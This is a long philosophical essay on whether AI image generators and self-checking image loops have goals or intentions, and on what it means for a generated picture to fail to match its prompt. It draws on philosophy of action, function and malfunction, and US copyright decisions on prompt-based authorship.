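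Jaiswal and colleagues instruct the critic to check whether there is space for a new element and, if there isn't, to zoom out first. In a crowded picture of tigers, zooming out makes room for another tiger without adding one. Dung counts this kind of behaviour as planning only if the system has learned that one thing is useful for getting another. People wrote the rule about zooming out, but recognising that it applies to a crowded picture presumably depends on what the critic learned in training. A reward-tuned image model might also qualify in a small way, because its training strengthened early steps that led to a higher final score.

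Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He requires beliefs to be separate from motives, to combine with different motives, and to change with new evidence. The critic's information about the tigers comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. It changes when the verifier gives new answers, and "there are five tigers" would be just as useful if the request were for four. But the loop never has the critic consider whether the goal of six tigers is worth pursuing. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without being able to reflect on them, so the lack of reflection makes intentionality doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

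### A threshold for agency

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that degrees aren't enough, because there is still a difference in kind between having some features of an agent and being one. They avoid making life or consciousness a condition. On their account, three factors must influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

- its accessible history, which is what this individual has learned and achieved;
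- its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of things it can do and can add to;
- its environment.

The agent's actions and goals must in turn change these factors. Every self-driven system has goals that its designer or evolution gave it, but an agent can also develop new ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open all sorts of other objects.

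A plain image model clearly falls short of having goals of its own. Its weights don't change between requests, it keeps no record of past runs, and it can only turn noise into pictures. A planning and self-checking loop adds a short history, because the critic receives its own earlier instructions. It also adds an environment of drafts that the system changes. But the system has the same four choices in every round, and nothing in the design carries over to the next request.

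Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss a similar system, Coscientist, in which GPT-4 carries out chemistry experiments by searching the web, reading manuals, running code and operating laboratory equipment. They regard it as more like a tool than an agent because it can use only those four modules and its instructions reset after each experiment. By that standard, the tiger loop is also more like a tool than an agent.

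*ImageRSI* is a harder case because it draws advice from stored experience, and after a failed round it selects advice again based on the new defects. That looks like an accessible history, and perhaps the start of an adaptive repertoire. Whether it develops goals is less clear. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that an octopus that has learned to hunt with fish might start looking for fish whenever it goes hunting. Similarly, a system that had learned to sketch crowds in rows might aim for rows whenever someone asked for a crowd, which would be a small new goal that serves an old one. That falls well short of wanting to draw something nobody asked for, but the octopus's new goal also serves its old goal of catching prey.

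### Is the goal still the user's?

On one view, having a goal means detecting and correcting errors, so a system has a goal when it checks its image for the six objects a user requested and corrects the count. On the opposing view, the goal is the user's throughout, and the system works toward it only while handling the request and has nothing to pursue afterward.

A misread request helps to separate these views. Suppose a user asks for six tigers, but the language model that breaks down the request records "five tigers" by mistake. If the first draft shows six, the loop would remove one. Neither the user nor anyone at the company wants that, so their goals can't explain this particular change, but the standard stored in the loop can. That standard works against the user here, which a goal that was only the user's shouldn't be able to do.

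It doesn't matter much that the system's goal is short-lived, because someone who jumps to catch a falling cup also has a goal for only about a second. It also doesn't matter that the goal came from outside, because a soldier under orders still has a goal.

A better argument for the opposing view is that drawing six tigers serves no further purpose of the loop's. An illustrator may draw six because she wants to be paid or to please the client, so she has a reason to drop the number if it stops mattering to those aims. The loop has at most a general tendency to carry out requests, which is inactive between requests. Barandiaran and Rama could accept that the loop meets one of their requirements, since it responds to a failed draft by trying again or starting over, like the party guest looking for ginger ale in their example. They would still say that the loop has no goal of its own, because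 nothing happens to it if the user gets five tigers.

Both sides can be right if "its own" has two meanings. During a request, the loop has the goal of producing six tigers in the same sense that a thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees, but it isn't the source of that goal and has no stake in it. Keeping to six through several rounds also looks more like Bratman's commitment to a plan than anything in a plain run does. The loop would stop if the sixth tiger were already there, which is the kind of change that Ward and colleagues use to test for intention. Both are reasons to take the question of intention more seriously for the loop than for a plain run, though neither settles it.

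### Which part has the goal?

The generator doesn't have the goal of drawing six tigers. Its weights haven't changed, so it would draw the same five tigers again from the same prompt and random seed. The editor follows an instruction to add one tiger, and would do the same if the picture already had six. The verifier detects that a tiger is missing, but on its own it would keep giving the same picture a 0 without fixing it.

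The goal belongs to the whole loop, though the critic is the best candidate among its parts. The critic has the full request, the picture and the verifier's answers, and it uses the stored standard to choose the next action. But it can't change a picture by itself, and if the verifier wrongly gave every picture full marks, the critic might well stop at five. It is also replaceable. Jaiswal and colleagues tried four different language models as the critic, and the share of prompts solved ranged from 66.3% to 74.0%. They also ran the loop with three families of image model. The tendency to correct pictures persisted through all these changes, so it seems to depend on how the parts work together and not on any one of them.

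That answer depends on the design. In *DraCo* (2025), a single model that handles both text and pictures makes a draft, compares it with the prompt, writes down what needs editing and produces the final picture. Google's documentation also presents the interim images as part of one model's thinking. In designs like these, most of the loop is inside the model. "The model was trying to draw six tigers" could then be literally true of a whole run of drafting, checking and redrawing, at least in the sense that a thermostat tries to keep a room at a set temperature, but it would still be false of the first draft alone.

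## Does failure require intention?

If the first draft in a checking loop shows five tigers instead of six, most people would say it failed, without asking whether any part of the system was trying to draw six. They may be speaking loosely. Nobody can fail an exam without taking it, and perhaps all failure likewise requires someone to try to do something and not succeed. In that case, a thing without intentions can't fail, though it can disappoint the people who wanted something from it.

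### Failing at what one set out to do

Criminal courts often have to separate what a defendant meant to happen from what he merely expected. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), draws this distinction with what he calls the test of failure. On this test, a person intended an expected effect of her action if she would have considered the action a failure without that effect. If she would still have considered it a success, the effect was only a side effect.

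In one of Duff's examples, a teacher gives his student Pat a failing grade for her essay. She has annoyed him all term, and he would be glad to see her hurt. But suppose she shrugged off the grade and he still thought he had done his job, because the essay deserved to fail. Then he didn't intend to hurt her, although he wanted and expected her to be hurt.

The test also applies to a real case, in which Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. If Mrs Booth hadn't been afraid, the action would have failed as a way of frightening her, though it would have succeeded as a way of setting fire to the house. The action wouldn't have failed if everyone had got out unharmed. So on Duff's account Mrs Hyam didn't intend death or injury, even though she knew they were likely.

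Duff considers an objection about a fraudster who writes to Pat, pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The fraudster gets what he wanted, so the test seems to imply that he never intended to deceive her, which is absurd. Duff replies that the test depends on what the agent believed when he acted. When the fraudster posted the letter, he thought he would get nothing unless Pat believed it, so he did intend to deceive her.

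Control also matters to intention. Duff holds that someone throwing fair dice can't intend a double six, because she doesn't control how they land. She can only intend to throw them, and hope for a double six. If that is right, a five and a two are bad luck, but she hasn't failed at anything she intended.

The words "in her own eyes" are hard to apply to a machine. Ashton and Franklin suggest a test based on disappointment for learning systems that have a value function, a running estimate of how much reward is still to come. They don't work out the details, but presumably one would look for outcomes whose absence lowers the estimate. An image model ordinarily computes no such estimate when it generates an image.

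Duff's test closely links intention to the failure of an action, but it covers only actions, and it doesn't cover everything that people fail to do. Because watching the pool is his job, a lifeguard who falls asleep has failed to watch it, even though he wasn't trying to watch it at the time and may not have been thinking about it at all.

### Failed lawyers and failed art

Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Failed-Art and Failed Art-Theory*, gives a more general account of the link between failing and attempting. He starts with the example of lawyers, assuming for simplicity that passing the bar exam is all it takes to be one. Gym socks are not failed lawyers, because socks can't intend anything. Someone who decides to become a lawyer and is immediately killed by a bus isn't a failed lawyer either. To be a failed lawyer, a person must have taken the exam, and her performance on it must be the reason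 she isn't a lawyer.

Mag Uidhir holds that an attempt consists of a goal and an action, which the agent intends to achieve the goal in a certain manner. The attempt succeeds only if the agent achieves the goal in that manner. He gives the example of a poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand so that his opponent will think it is strong. The opponent ignores the size of the bet, but something about the way the player pushes in his chips makes her fold. The player wins the hand, but his bluff has failed.

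Mag Uidhir applies this to art in four steps:

1. Something can be art only if intentions play a real part in making it art.
2. Intentions play that part by directing an attempt.
3. Attempts can fail.
4. So a theory of art must leave room for failed art, meaning objects that come from the right sort of attempt and aren't art because the attempt failed.

Bad art is still art, so it isn't what Mag Uidhir means by failed art. The maker also doesn't need the concept of art. A twelfth-century Incan potter who lacked it could still have succeeded at something that was enough to make her pot a work of art. Mag Uidhir developed the argument in his book *Art & Art-Attempts* (2013). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one consequence is that an artist can't turn something into art just by declaring that it is.

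Dependence on intention is a premise here, and the possibility of failure follows from it. But we can't conclude that something depends on intention just because it can fail, unless we already know that only attempts can fail.

Xhignesse, in *Failures of Intention and Failed-Art*, thinks even the forward argument proves too much. He distinguishes performative failure, where someone doesn't carry out an action properly, from conformative failure, where they carry it out but don't get the result they wanted. Suppose a man sets out to state the whole numbers from 1 to 5 in ascending order and says "1, 2, 4, 3, 5". He has failed to state them in order. The same words would have made a bad attempt at counting to 5, but Xhignesse denies that the man produced a failed count, because counting was never his goal.

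If failure requires intention, a result counts as a failed X only if its maker was directly aiming at X. Someone who makes art without aiming to can still botch the job, but the product is then non-art rather than failed art. Xhignesse concludes that art's dependence on intention guarantees only that artists can fail performatively, and he thinks philosophers should look for failure in attempts rather than in the resulting objects.

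That is a reasonable way to talk about art, and it ties failed attempts even more closely to intention, but it doesn't show that all failures are failed attempts. Gym socks can fail as socks if the elastic goes, even though they can't be failed lawyers.

### Hearts and brakes

The socks fail because they no longer do what socks are for. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who thought it obvious that members of any functional category can be defective. A corkscrew that can't pull a cork is still a corkscrew, since otherwise there could be no broken corkscrews.

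For parts of the body, Millikan and another philosopher, Karen Neander, look for the standard in evolutionary history. On Neander's account, a part functions properly when it can do whatever natural selection favoured such parts for doing, and malfunctions when it can't. Hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped blood well lived to have offspring. The thumping noise hearts make didn't help those animals, so a heart must be able to pump to work properly, but it doesn't have to thump. On this account, a heart can malfunction even though nobody chose its function and it isn't trying to do anything.

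Robert Cummins gives a rival account, in which a part's function is what it contributes to the workings of the whole. Millikan objected that this account has trouble with malfunction. A stopped heart contributes nothing, so it is hard to see what function it could be failing to perform. An account that defines function by the history of hearts in general avoids this problem, because a stopped heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one.

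Floridi and colleagues mention Paul Davies, who argued that the historical account explains malfunction no better than Cummins's does. One worry is that if a heart is by definition something that can do what selection favoured hearts for doing, then a stopped heart isn't a heart, so it can't be a defective one. Defenders of the historical account can avoid this by identifying hearts by their descent and how they grow, and using the ability to pump only as the standard for whether a heart works properly.

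A tougher sceptic could say that natural selection explains why hearts pump without making it true that they are supposed to. This is hard to refute outright. But a cardiologist can be wrong about whether a heart is failing, and its owner's wishes don't settle the matter, since someone who wants to die can have a healthy heart. The standard for heart failure therefore seems much more like something doctors discover than something they impose.

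Neander held that a brake is a brake because of what its designer or maker intended it to do, whatever its structure. A brake with worn pads can fail without intending anything, but its function is still to stop the car because somebody intended it to. If brakes were the only example, we could conclude that every failure involves an intention somewhere, though not always in the thing that fails. Hearts are a better counterexample to the claim that failure requires intention, provided that history can supply a standard for what they should do.

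Neither account implies that every disappointing result is a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues point out that an anti-aircraft missile in perfect working order may miss. Whether it is malfunctioning depends on whether it can hit the kind of target its designers built it to hit. They also mention a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut, the telephone has not malfunctioned, because it was not made to hold doors.

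### Mistakes without minds

Living things can also get something wrong when all their parts work properly. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is healthy and behaving as reed warblers do, but it is feeding the wrong chick. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) makes errors of this general kind central to its account of goal-directed behaviour.

They propose that such behaviour can go well or badly without intention, consciousness or language. They start from a formula of Ernest Nagel's, in which stating a part's function presupposes that the whole system is directed to some goal. They add that the system must act to reach the goal, and that the part must do its work appropriately and at the right time. They define an action as behaviour directed at something in the surroundings, such as food or a predator.

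Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Clotting should start when someone is injured and stop when the wound is closed. A clot may form when it shouldn't and block an artery, or fail to form when it should and leave the person bleeding dangerously. Clotting can also start too late or stop too early. We can call these errors without attributing a purpose to the blood, because the body's needs determine when a clot is required.

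The account is most useful in explaining how the errors arise. The platelets that start a clot cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes, and specifically to a short repeated sequence of amino acids within it. Hill and colleagues call this a marker, meaning something physical that indicates an action is needed. A marker is usually reliable, but two different situations can have similar markers, which makes mistakes and mimicry possible.

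This lets us distinguish a mistake from a malfunction. If a platelet can't respond to collagen because its receptor is missing or damaged, part of the system is malfunctioning. If something resembling the usual marker sets off an intact receptor when there is no wound, the response is a mistake, even though the receptor may be working normally. There can also be a malfunction without a mistake, since a damaged receptor does no harm when there is no bleeding.

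The same account covers behaviour that an animal has to finish before its purpose is fulfilled. A bird, for example, builds its nest before there are any eggs to test it. Hill and colleagues argue that the bird must therefore work towards some internal standard for a nest, and that a mistake is a departure from that standard. They leave biologists to find out whether the bird does this by following simple rules or by something more like thought.

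Hill and colleagues also use "function" more loosely than Neander does. They determine whether a part has a certain role by asking whether removing or altering it changes the outcome, and they set aside why the part exists. Their account of mistakes therefore doesn't depend on the dispute about history, but it does depend on the claim that organisms have goals, such as staying alive.

If clotting is an action, actions can fail without intention, which contradicts the simplest reading of Duff. He could fairly reply that he was analysing what people do, and that "action" means less when applied to platelets. But when a person bleeds to death because her blood won't clot, something has clearly gone wrong, whether or not we call clotting an action.

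### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues deny that software can fail, which is surprising because designed things seem to fail easily. They distinguish two ways an artefact, or man-made object, can go wrong.

An object dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. Examples are a car's starter motor that sometimes doesn't start the engine because it has a few missing teeth, and a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. An object misfunctions when it has an unwanted and avoidable side effect, even if it does its job. One real example is a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer. A petrol car doesn't misfunction by polluting the air, since burning petrol always does that. Floridi and colleagues accept that this judgement may change as cleaner cars become widely available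 at a similar cost.

Whether an object dysfunctions depends on how it compares with others of the same type. If every ballpoint pen of a certain model writes badly on most paper, the fault is in the design, and no single pen dysfunctions, because each writes as well as the others.

To show why this matters for software, Floridi and colleagues compare the production of a screwdriver with that of a small program that calculates factorials. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 24.)

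| Stage | Screwdriver | Factorial program |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Turn screws | Find the factorial of a whole number |
| Function | Rotation | Take a whole number and return a whole number |
| Design | A tip that fits the screw and turns it | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply the number by the factorial of the number below it |
| Programming | None | Write the rule in the language C |
| Physical form | Metal tip, plastic handle | A computer with enough memory |

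A screwdriver can go wrong at any stage. Someone might choose the wrong function, such as hitting the screw, or design a tip that doesn't fit. Even if the design is good, a screwdriver that leaves the factory with a soft tip dysfunctions, because it is worse than others of its type.

Suppose a programmer writes a plus sign where the factorial program needs a multiplication sign. Given 4, the program returns 11 instead of 24, and so does every copy. No copy is less reliable than the rest, so by the definition no copy dysfunctions. If a single copy goes wrong because its disk is scratched, Floridi and colleagues blame the hardware. If the compiler, which translates source code for the machine, introduces an error, they blame the compiler and apply the same reasoning to it.

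Their own example is a program that should multiply x by y but adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. They argue that we should judge a copy of the program against addition, which it performs perfectly, and that the error is the designer's.

Floridi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the file name boot.ini, which the operating system was already using for its start-up instructions. Several thousand computers then wouldn't start. They argue that no copy of the update misfunctioned, since there were no normal copies to compare it with. They do accept that a type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if another type does the same job without the side effect. If one word processor restarted whenever someone changed languages in a certain way, and another didn't, the first would misfunction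 in this sense. But they attribute this to the design too, and conclude that Millikan was wrong to think that anything with a function can be defective.

A program can fail even when every copy has the same fault. Copying software is so exact that a fault in one copy is normally a fault in all of them, which isn't true of screwdrivers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the usual terms: a machine that doesn't do what its program requires malfunctions, and a program that doesn't meet its specification is flawed or has a bug. A program with a bug still falls short of a standard, even if we reserve the word "malfunction" for machines.

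The decision to judge the faulty program against addition is also questionable. Every program does what its own code tells the machine to do, so if the code sets the standard, no program could ever be wrong. Floridi and colleagues avoid this problem for cameras by saying that if every camera of a certain model took no pictures, we could call the model dysfunctional in comparison with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, we could compare the faulty program with multiplication programs in general, and it would do very badly. They reply that software faults are always design errors, but so is the fault in the useless camera model.

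### Who controls what a program does?

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, attack the claim that every software fault is due either to hardware or to design. They argue that it rests on two assumptions. One, which they call complete control, is that the engineer fully determines a machine's behaviour through the software. The other is self-containedness, the idea that a piece of software is a separate unit with clear limits.

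They argue that complete control is impossible because software is now so complex that no technique can reliably find every fault in it. That is true, but it seems to matter more for blame than for where the error lies. An error nobody could have found may still be an error in the design, just as a bridge may have a flaw that no inspection of the time would have revealed.

Their case against self-containedness seems stronger. Many people and organisations now help make and run a program, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. Suppose an app sends place names to a map service run by another company and uses the first result. For years, the first result for "Paris" is the city in France. Then the company changes the order of its results, as it's entitled to, and the app starts sending people to Paris, Texas. The app's code hasn't changed,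 and the map service is working as its owners intend.

Floridi and colleagues could say that the app's designer should have foreseen this, and sometimes that would be fair. But if failing to prepare for every possible later change counts as a design error, the claim that all faults are design errors becomes true by definition. In a short notice of their paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), de Haas and Houkes say that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

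Nobody in this dispute thinks software has to intend anything to fail. The participants disagree about whether the fault lies in the program, its design or the arrangements around it.

### Whose intention, if any

Much of the argument over failure and intention comes from using one word for three relations between a thing and a standard.

| What happens | Example | Is intention needed, and whose? |
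|---|---|---|
| Someone fails at what she attempts | Mrs Hyam's fire doesn't frighten Mrs Booth | Yes, that of the person making the attempt |
| Something fails to do what it is for | A brake doesn't stop the car, or a heart doesn't pump | For the brake, that of its designers or users; for the heart, nobody's, if history can give it a function |
| Something fails to meet a standard that someone applies | A pony is too tall for its class at a show | None in the pony, but somebody has to set the limit and choose to apply it |

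Biological mistakes don't fit neatly into the table. The warbler feeding a cuckoo misses a goal, which resembles a failed attempt, but Hill and colleagues' account doesn't require the warbler to have an intention. A thermostat with a broken boiler also misses a goal. It seems best to keep "attempt" for cases that involve an intention and to say only that the warbler and the thermostat miss their goals.

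The same object can pass by one standard and fail by another. A dummy burglar alarm on the front of a house does not attempt anything, and as long as burglars stay away, it does what its makers designed it to do. An insurance inspector who tests it will still fail it.

The inspector brings his own standard, and people can bring any standard they like. A visitor could correctly complain that the family's cat fails to bark, but nobody would think anything was wrong with the cat. The height limit matters to the pony's result because the owner entered it in that class, and the inspector's test matters because the householder wants a cheaper policy. To say that something has failed in more than the cat's sense, we need a reason like these for applying the standard to it.

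## When an image does not match its prompt, what has failed?

A user who types "six tigers in the snow" and gets five has good reason to object. She asked for six, and the company sells the product as a way to get pictures of what people ask for. Something went wrong, but what fell short depends on which part of the arrangement we judge and by which standard.

| Level | Standard | Verdict on the five tigers |
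|---|---|---|
| The run | The program's instructions | No failure, if every step ran as written |
| The trained model | How often it gets such counts right | One picture can't show this |
| The product | What the company sells it to do | It failed |
| The maker | What the staff set out to build | They failed, if they were aiming for correct counts |
| The user | The picture she wanted | She didn't get it |

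A run can go wrong, for example if a faulty memory chip corrupts the unfinished image. A rough way to check for this is to repeat the run with the same seed, the number that sets its random starting point. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), Midjourney users who reuse a seed and a prompt get nearly identical images. If the same five tigers come back, a temporary hardware fault probably didn't cause them, and the product didn't do its job even though the computation ran correctly.

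The trained model is harder to judge. Suppose it draws the right number of objects in 95% of runs. Someone who makes twenty pictures then has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong count (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a single miss is weak evidence about the model. If it drew the right number in only 30% of runs, it would be a poor model for counting, however well it estimated noise.

Even when the product has clearly failed, the image model may not have caused the failure, because a language model may have changed "six tigers" to "a group of tigers" before the image model received the prompt.

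If a company's engineers never worked on getting the number of objects in an image right, the company hasn't tried and failed to do so. It may still have sold a product that doesn't match its description.

The user didn't get her picture, but that may not be a failed attempt either. She may be like Duff's dice thrower, who can only hope for a double six. A user can intend to get six tigers from a model that nearly always counts correctly, but if the model rarely does, she can only intend to send the prompt and hope for six.

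### Is it a design error?

Floridi and colleagues would presumably blame the design, as they do for the multiplication program that adds. But somebody wrote that program's instruction to add, whereas an image model draws five tigers as a result of training rather than a written instruction. If the model had a specification, it presumably didn't cover tigers.

The specification doesn't mention tigers, but this matters less than it seems to, because "draw what the prompt describes" covers them. The specification of a factorial program likewise covers the number 4 without mentioning it, because it covers every whole number.

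A programmer can read the factorial rule and work out that it gives the right answer for 4, but nobody can read the training set-up of an image model and work out that it will draw six tigers. The designers chose the pictures, the captions, the loss and perhaps a judge for reward tuning, and any of these choices could be a mistake. If the captions were careless about numbers and better ones were available, "design error" seems fair. If no known training method would have got the number right, the mismatch is more accurately called a limit of the design rather than an error.

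What counts as an error can also change as people learn. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discusses a Mars rover that learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. The engineers may not have anticipated this, but she argues that later designs should allow for it, for instance with extra sensors. By the same reasoning, when a model first miscounts tigers, its makers learn what to work on. If they could fix the problem but are still selling a model that makes the same mistake three versions later, they have made an error.

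### A shopping list with no shopper

In Anscombe's story, the shopper's list and the detective's record may contain the same words. If both say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the shopper bought the wrong item and the detective recorded the purchase incorrectly.

When a picture doesn't match the words "six tigers in the snow", which one is wrong depends on how the words are used. If a picture library uses them to caption a photograph of five tigers, the caption is wrong. If a user types them as a prompt and gets five tigers, the picture is wrong, and changing the prompt to "five" won't fix it. Image models learn from captions, which record what is in a picture, but people give them prompts, which work more like instructions. An error in a training caption can therefore lead a model to produce an image that doesn't match its prompt.

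But Anscombe places the shopper's mistake in his performance, and in a plain run nobody has the shopper's role. If a customer fed her list into a vending machine and it dropped a tub of margarine, she would still say that the goods were wrong, not the list. The list is still the standard because she is using it to order things, which doesn't require a shopper. Nobody, though, has made a shopper's kind of mistake, such as misreading a word or picking up the wrong tub without looking. A prompt can likewise be a standard for the picture even though nobody has tried and failed to meet it.

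An image system that checks its own pictures comes closer to having something like a shopper who checks purchases against a list. Suppose the prompt asks for six tigers and the picture shows five. If the system's verifier counts a stray tail as the sixth tiger and the system stops there, the mismatch does come from misreading the picture.

### What the picture shows

Saying that a picture doesn't match its prompt also assumes we know what the picture shows. Suppose a striped patch behind the birch could be a sixth tiger or the shadow of some branches.

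The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that pictures have a standard of correctness for what people see in them, whereas someone who sees a tiger in a cloud is neither right nor wrong. In a painting, the painter's intention sets the standard, as long as she has carried it out well enough for a suitable viewer to see what she meant. If she painted a patch as a shadow, a viewer who takes it for a tiger is mistaken. In a photograph, the causal process plays a large part in setting the standard. A patch in the photograph is a tiger if a tiger was standing there when the shutter opened, even if the photographer never noticed it.

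A generated picture has no painter, and no tiger stood in front of a camera. If the user's intention decided what the picture shows, the patch would be a tiger because she wanted six, but a vague enough picture would then match almost any prompt. She also had no part in making the patch and first saw it when it was finished.

The causal process doesn't help much either. Real tigers appear in many of the training photographs, but none of them is the tiger behind this birch. Chen and colleagues could use a probe to read the outline of the main object from a network's activations, but someone looking at a picture can't be expected to run a probe to find out what it shows.

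What the image depicts then depends on what careful viewers can see in it. Yue and Vance relied on this standard when they had people count objects without seeing the prompts. By this standard, a generated picture falls somewhere between a cloud and a painting, at least until someone uses it. If the user publishes it in a story about five tigers, that use may settle that the patch is a shadow.

We can't use Wollheim's standard to decide whether the picture should have contained six tigers. A painter who loses count and paints five has made a picture of five tigers, and a viewer who sees five sees it correctly. We need somebody's goal to justify the complaint that there should have been six.

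### Whose goals are at work?

Popa argues that the goals behind an AI system's behaviour belong to the people who research, design and approve it. She grants such systems a minimal kind of agency, which requires only that a thing is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal or norm. An AI system's norms come from the problems people want it to solve, rather than from survival and reproduction as an animal's do, though the system may set sub-goals along the way.

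One of Popa's examples is software that monitors people's mental health and classifies a patient as recovered too early. It may be impossible to find the operation that went wrong, which she calls the opacity problem. But people can still see that the software failed by comparing what it did with what its designers intended. The same comparison works well for the tigers, since people don't need to find the weights responsible to see that a product designed to follow prompts didn't follow one.

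Her account fits less well with the checking loop that misreads the request and removes a tiger from a correct draft. Popa could call having five tigers a sub-goal that the system formed to serve the user's request. That seems right, but it is still a goal that no person has. Popa is more convincing on where the goals come from and who is answerable for them than on whether they are only ever human goals.

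A broader objection to focusing on people's goals is that neither users nor makers foresee the picture. The user did not know where the tigers would stand, and the engineers may never have thought about tigers.

Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, start from this unpredictability and argue that Midjourney is neither an agent nor a tool. It isn't an agent in the way its user is, because there is no reason to think it has mental states, and working without direct control isn't enough, since wine splashing into a glass does that too. It isn't an ordinary tool either, because when an old drum machine becomes unpredictable we call it broken, whereas Midjourney's unpredictability is "a feature, not a bug".

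Midjourney has been compared to a plot of land. A prompter writes, waits and revises, much as a gardener sows, waits to see what comes up, and prunes. Both have real but incomplete control over the result.

In the gardening comparison, a missing tiger is like a bulb that didn't come up. The gardener is disappointed, but nothing is wrong with the soil. The comparison fits details that the prompt leaves open, such as where the tigers stand, but it badly fits the number of tigers, which the prompt specifies. Young and Terrone say that a prompt for a sunflower will produce sunflowers, not pumpkins. Even in gardening some results count as wrong, since a gardener who sowed sunflower seeds and got pumpkins would complain to the shop.

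A user may be able to rely on getting the right number of tigers, as a gardener can rely on a plant's species, or the number may be as hard to predict as the exact size of a bloom. Which is true depends partly on the product and changes over time. Young and Terrone write that a user can't ask Midjourney for a sunflower that takes up exactly a third of the canvas. Arielli, in *On Vector Agency*, describes additions to Stable Diffusion that make a picture follow a sketch or an edge map, which would bring a user much closer to getting that sunflower.

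Arielli distributes agency across people and machines. The users, the designers, the artists whose work is in the training data, the model and chance all pull the picture in some direction, with varying force, and the picture is the combined result. In his example, a prompt for an Impressionist garden might activate a pull towards water lilies from Monet's paintings and another towards figures in motion from Degas's. In our case, the word "six" may pull one way and the many training pictures of smaller groups another, and the random start may settle the outcome. Noller's *Extended human agency* (2024) also treats AI as a relation between people and machines, in which AI extends human agency. Popa discusses a similar proposal by Johnson and Verdicchio, who divide agency among the designer, the user and the system but attribute intention and responsibility only to the people.

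The combined influence of many contributors may explain how the picture came to have five tigers, but it can't make five the wrong number. If wind and current carry a boat onto a rock, neither has made a mistake, and the boat has gone wrong only because the sailor was heading for the harbour. So even if agency is spread over many contributors, a failure still requires someone's goal or a goal stored in the system.

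Arielli's scale of user control is more helpful here. It runs from writing a one-word prompt, through writing detailed prompts, choosing among results and editing them, to adjusting or retraining the model. A user further along the scale can be responsible for more of a failure. An artist who retrains a model on her own tiger drawings, with the wrong numbers in the captions, is both user and maker, so the design error is hers.

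The objection about foresight doesn't show that people's goals are irrelevant, because a general goal can cover cases that nobody thought of. A customer who orders soup can't foresee exactly what will arrive, and whoever wrote the recipe didn't foresee this customer, but the soup is still wrong if it arrives frozen. The objection is stronger against the idea that the whole picture carries out the user's intention. American copyright law has had to decide a similar question.

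### How far does a prompt control the picture?

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone didn't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. In its view, even detailed directions aren't enough if the person has no influence over how they are carried out.

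The Office tested a long prompt on Google's Gemini. It described a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and specified "highly detailed wood". The picture showed the cat, glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood, and a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned held the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compares revising a prompt, however many times, to re-rolling dice, and choosing among the results to tending a "living garden". Young and Terrone also use gardening as their model, but they think it leaves room for the user to be an artist.

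The Office treats control rather than predictability as the issue, so a result can still be a person's own even if they didn't foresee it. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself.

A prompt can set a standard even if the user doesn't control how the system carries it out, just as a diner's order determines whether she got the right dish even though she doesn't control the kitchen. The Office itself had to compare the picture with the prompt to say that the detailed wood was missing. Its conclusion about control matters more for deciding who is at fault, because the less control a user has over how the system turns her words into a picture, the less responsible she is for a mismatch.

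The Gemini test is from early 2025, and systems have improved since. The Office said that its conclusion might change if users gain more control, but also that more automatic rewriting of prompts might reduce their control. Systems that plan and check pictures could increase users' control in some ways and reduce it in others. A user may get six tigers more reliably but have less say in how the system makes the picture.

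Later court decisions haven't settled how much control is enough for copyright. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, which left in place a ruling that a picture made without any human creator can't have copyright. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, Thaler wanted the machine recognised as the creator, so the case didn't decide what a person who uses AI must contribute. The same article describes a Munich court's refusal to protect some generated images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them. The judge said protection might still be possible where a person contributes more.

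A pending American case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is more directly about prompts. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) explains that Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make a picture that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Allen argues that this is no different from using a camera. The Copyright Office replies that the system determined the final expression, however much effort and repetition went into the prompts. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides have asked for summary judgment, which would decide the case without a trial.

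### Ambiguous prompts

Suppose a user types "six tigers and lions in the snow", wanting six tigers and a few lions, and the picture shows three of each. Both are fair readings of the words, so the picture matches the prompt but not what she had in mind. A picture with only five animals would be wrong on either reading. A shopper whose list said "six apples and pears" wouldn't have made a mistake by bringing home three of each, though he might have phoned to ask. An image system that can hold a conversation could also have asked, so a product that always guesses may fall short even when its picture matches the prompt.

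Other prompts leave out details that the user could have stated. The human hand in the cat picture broke no explicit instruction, but the Copyright Office was right to find it incongruous. People leave many things out of a request, such as how many fingers a hand has, because they expect others to take them for granted.

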